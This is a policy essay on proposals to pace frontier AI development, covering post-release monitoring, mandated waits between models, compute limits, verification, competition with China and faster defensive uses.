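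Monitoring after release can catch what earlier tests missed, as happened when Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Developers look for signs of misuse and close the accounts responsible. Under Amodei's plan, they would also have to disclose serious incidents. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) doubts that regular reports would keep up, since a lot could go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027. Monitoring also reduces users' privacy, and it doesn't work on models that people run on their own computers. But monitoring closed models can still give warning of how those models might be misused. If criminals start using a closed model for a new kind of fraud, banks have some months to prepare before an open model can do the same.

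Both testing and monitoring need people outside the companies who can understand the results. Lifland and colleagues want the US government to be able to measure frontier models itself. Britain's AI Security Institute is the best evidence that this can work, because it has found dangerous cyber abilities using its own tests. But someone must also have the legal power to act on the dangers such an institute finds.

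### Slowing or pausing development

Support for slowing AI now extends into the companies that build it. In July 2026, more than 1,200 of their employees asked the American government to help create the tools to slow development if necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted the ability to slow development rather than an immediate pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), lawmakers behind three state AI laws went further, calling on developers to agree on a common pace immediately.

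Others want a ban on the most advanced AI. A 2025 statement, quoted by Turning Point USA, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and there is "strong public buy-in". Bengio and Hinton both signed it.

Leicht distinguishes three ways to slow AI development without stopping it: limiting resources such as computing power, requiring models to pass safety standards before further development, and capping how much progress companies can make in a given period. Lifland and colleagues offer a detailed version of the first. A company would have to spend, for example, at least 70% of its computing power on serving customers and 25% on safety research whose code and results it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including making models more capable. Leicht thinks limits on resources are fairly easy to game.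 A company could presumably label research as serving customers, or find ways to do more with its 5%.

Another approach is to make companies wait before they use a new model to help build the next one. The proposed waits vary widely. The table is based on the assumptions that a company normally needs 120 days to get from one frontier model to the next and makes no progress on the next model during the wait.

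| Proposal | Wait | Time between models | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's current experiment | 14 days | 134 days | 12% |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60–90 days | 180–210 days | 50–75% |
| Lifland and colleagues' suggestion | about nine months | about 390 days | 225% |

The real slowdown would be smaller, because Anthropic could keep working with its older models. Its experiment is therefore a very mild speed limit, though the wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). The company also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei called the delay proactive and said no security incident had prompted it.

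One difficulty is verification. In the SiliconANGLE guest column *Pacing AI won't solve the governance gap* (2026), Emre Kazim compares AI governance to the nuclear arms agreements of 1972. The Soviet Union would not accept inspectors, so each side monitored the other's missiles by satellite. Satellites can locate a data center but can't show whether its computers are serving customers or training a new model. Embedded evaluators could check this if both countries let them in.

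A country that slows down may also lose its lead. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI. A six-week delay by every American company would use up about a fifth of that lead, and a one-year pause would more than erase it if Chinese developers carried on at full speed. Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distill and less advanced methods to steal.

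Whether a pause would help defenders also depends on how much open developers rely on copying the frontier. Suppose a dangerous capability would appear at the frontier in January and in open models in July. If frontier companies pause for six months and open developers keep advancing on their own, both reach it in July and defenders lose their six-month buffer to adapt. If open developers depend entirely on copying the frontier, they reach it the following January, so the buffer is still six months and everyone has had an extra six months to prepare. The truth is probably somewhere in between, but I haven't seen an estimate of where.

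In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race. A leading company has an interest in rules that preserve its lead. This conflict of interest is a reason to have legislators limit the pace of AI development, rather than to leave it unlimited.

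### Whether the extra time would be used

Even if AI development slowed, society would still need to hire regulators and write technical standards. Kazim argues that society's safety shouldn't depend on competitors and rival governments agreeing to hold back, but considers independent verification more realistic because it can exist in a market that still rewards speed.

Amodei accepts part of this criticism, writing that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to show the problems that worry researchers today, so nobody could have done much with the time. Current models show those problems, and Amodei believes that even one or two extra years of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. Leicht adds that slower progress would give defenders and legislators time to react.

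Capability grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) during a response, where *L* is the response time and *d* is the doubling time, so slower AI progress and a faster response both narrow the gap. With a response time of 36 months and a doubling time of 3.6 months, capability grows about 1,000-fold before the response arrives. If AI slows so that the doubling time is 7.2 months, the growth is only 32-fold. Cutting the response time to 18 months instead has the same effect. But if nobody has started on a response, slower progress only postpones the problem, and it could make things worse by reducing politicians' sense of urgency. A slowdown is much more useful if it comes with a list of work to finish and a date for each item.

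### Speeding up defensive and beneficial uses

Delaying AI also harms people. Amodei expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He may be too optimistic, and his company sells AI, but if he is even partly right, a year's delay would lead to many preventable deaths.

Companies can slow some uses of a new model and not others. During Anthropic's 14-day wait, staff may not use the new model to make future models more capable, but they may use it for safety and security. Parekh reports that the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, using its models for much of the search. Toner wants governments to reward companies for building the newest capabilities into defensive software before attackers can get those capabilities.

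Attackers can use a published fix to locate the bug it repairs, as in the Firefox test with GLM 5.3. More money for finding bugs could therefore leave hospitals that are slow to install fixes worse off, unless some of it goes toward getting the fixes onto their computers within days.
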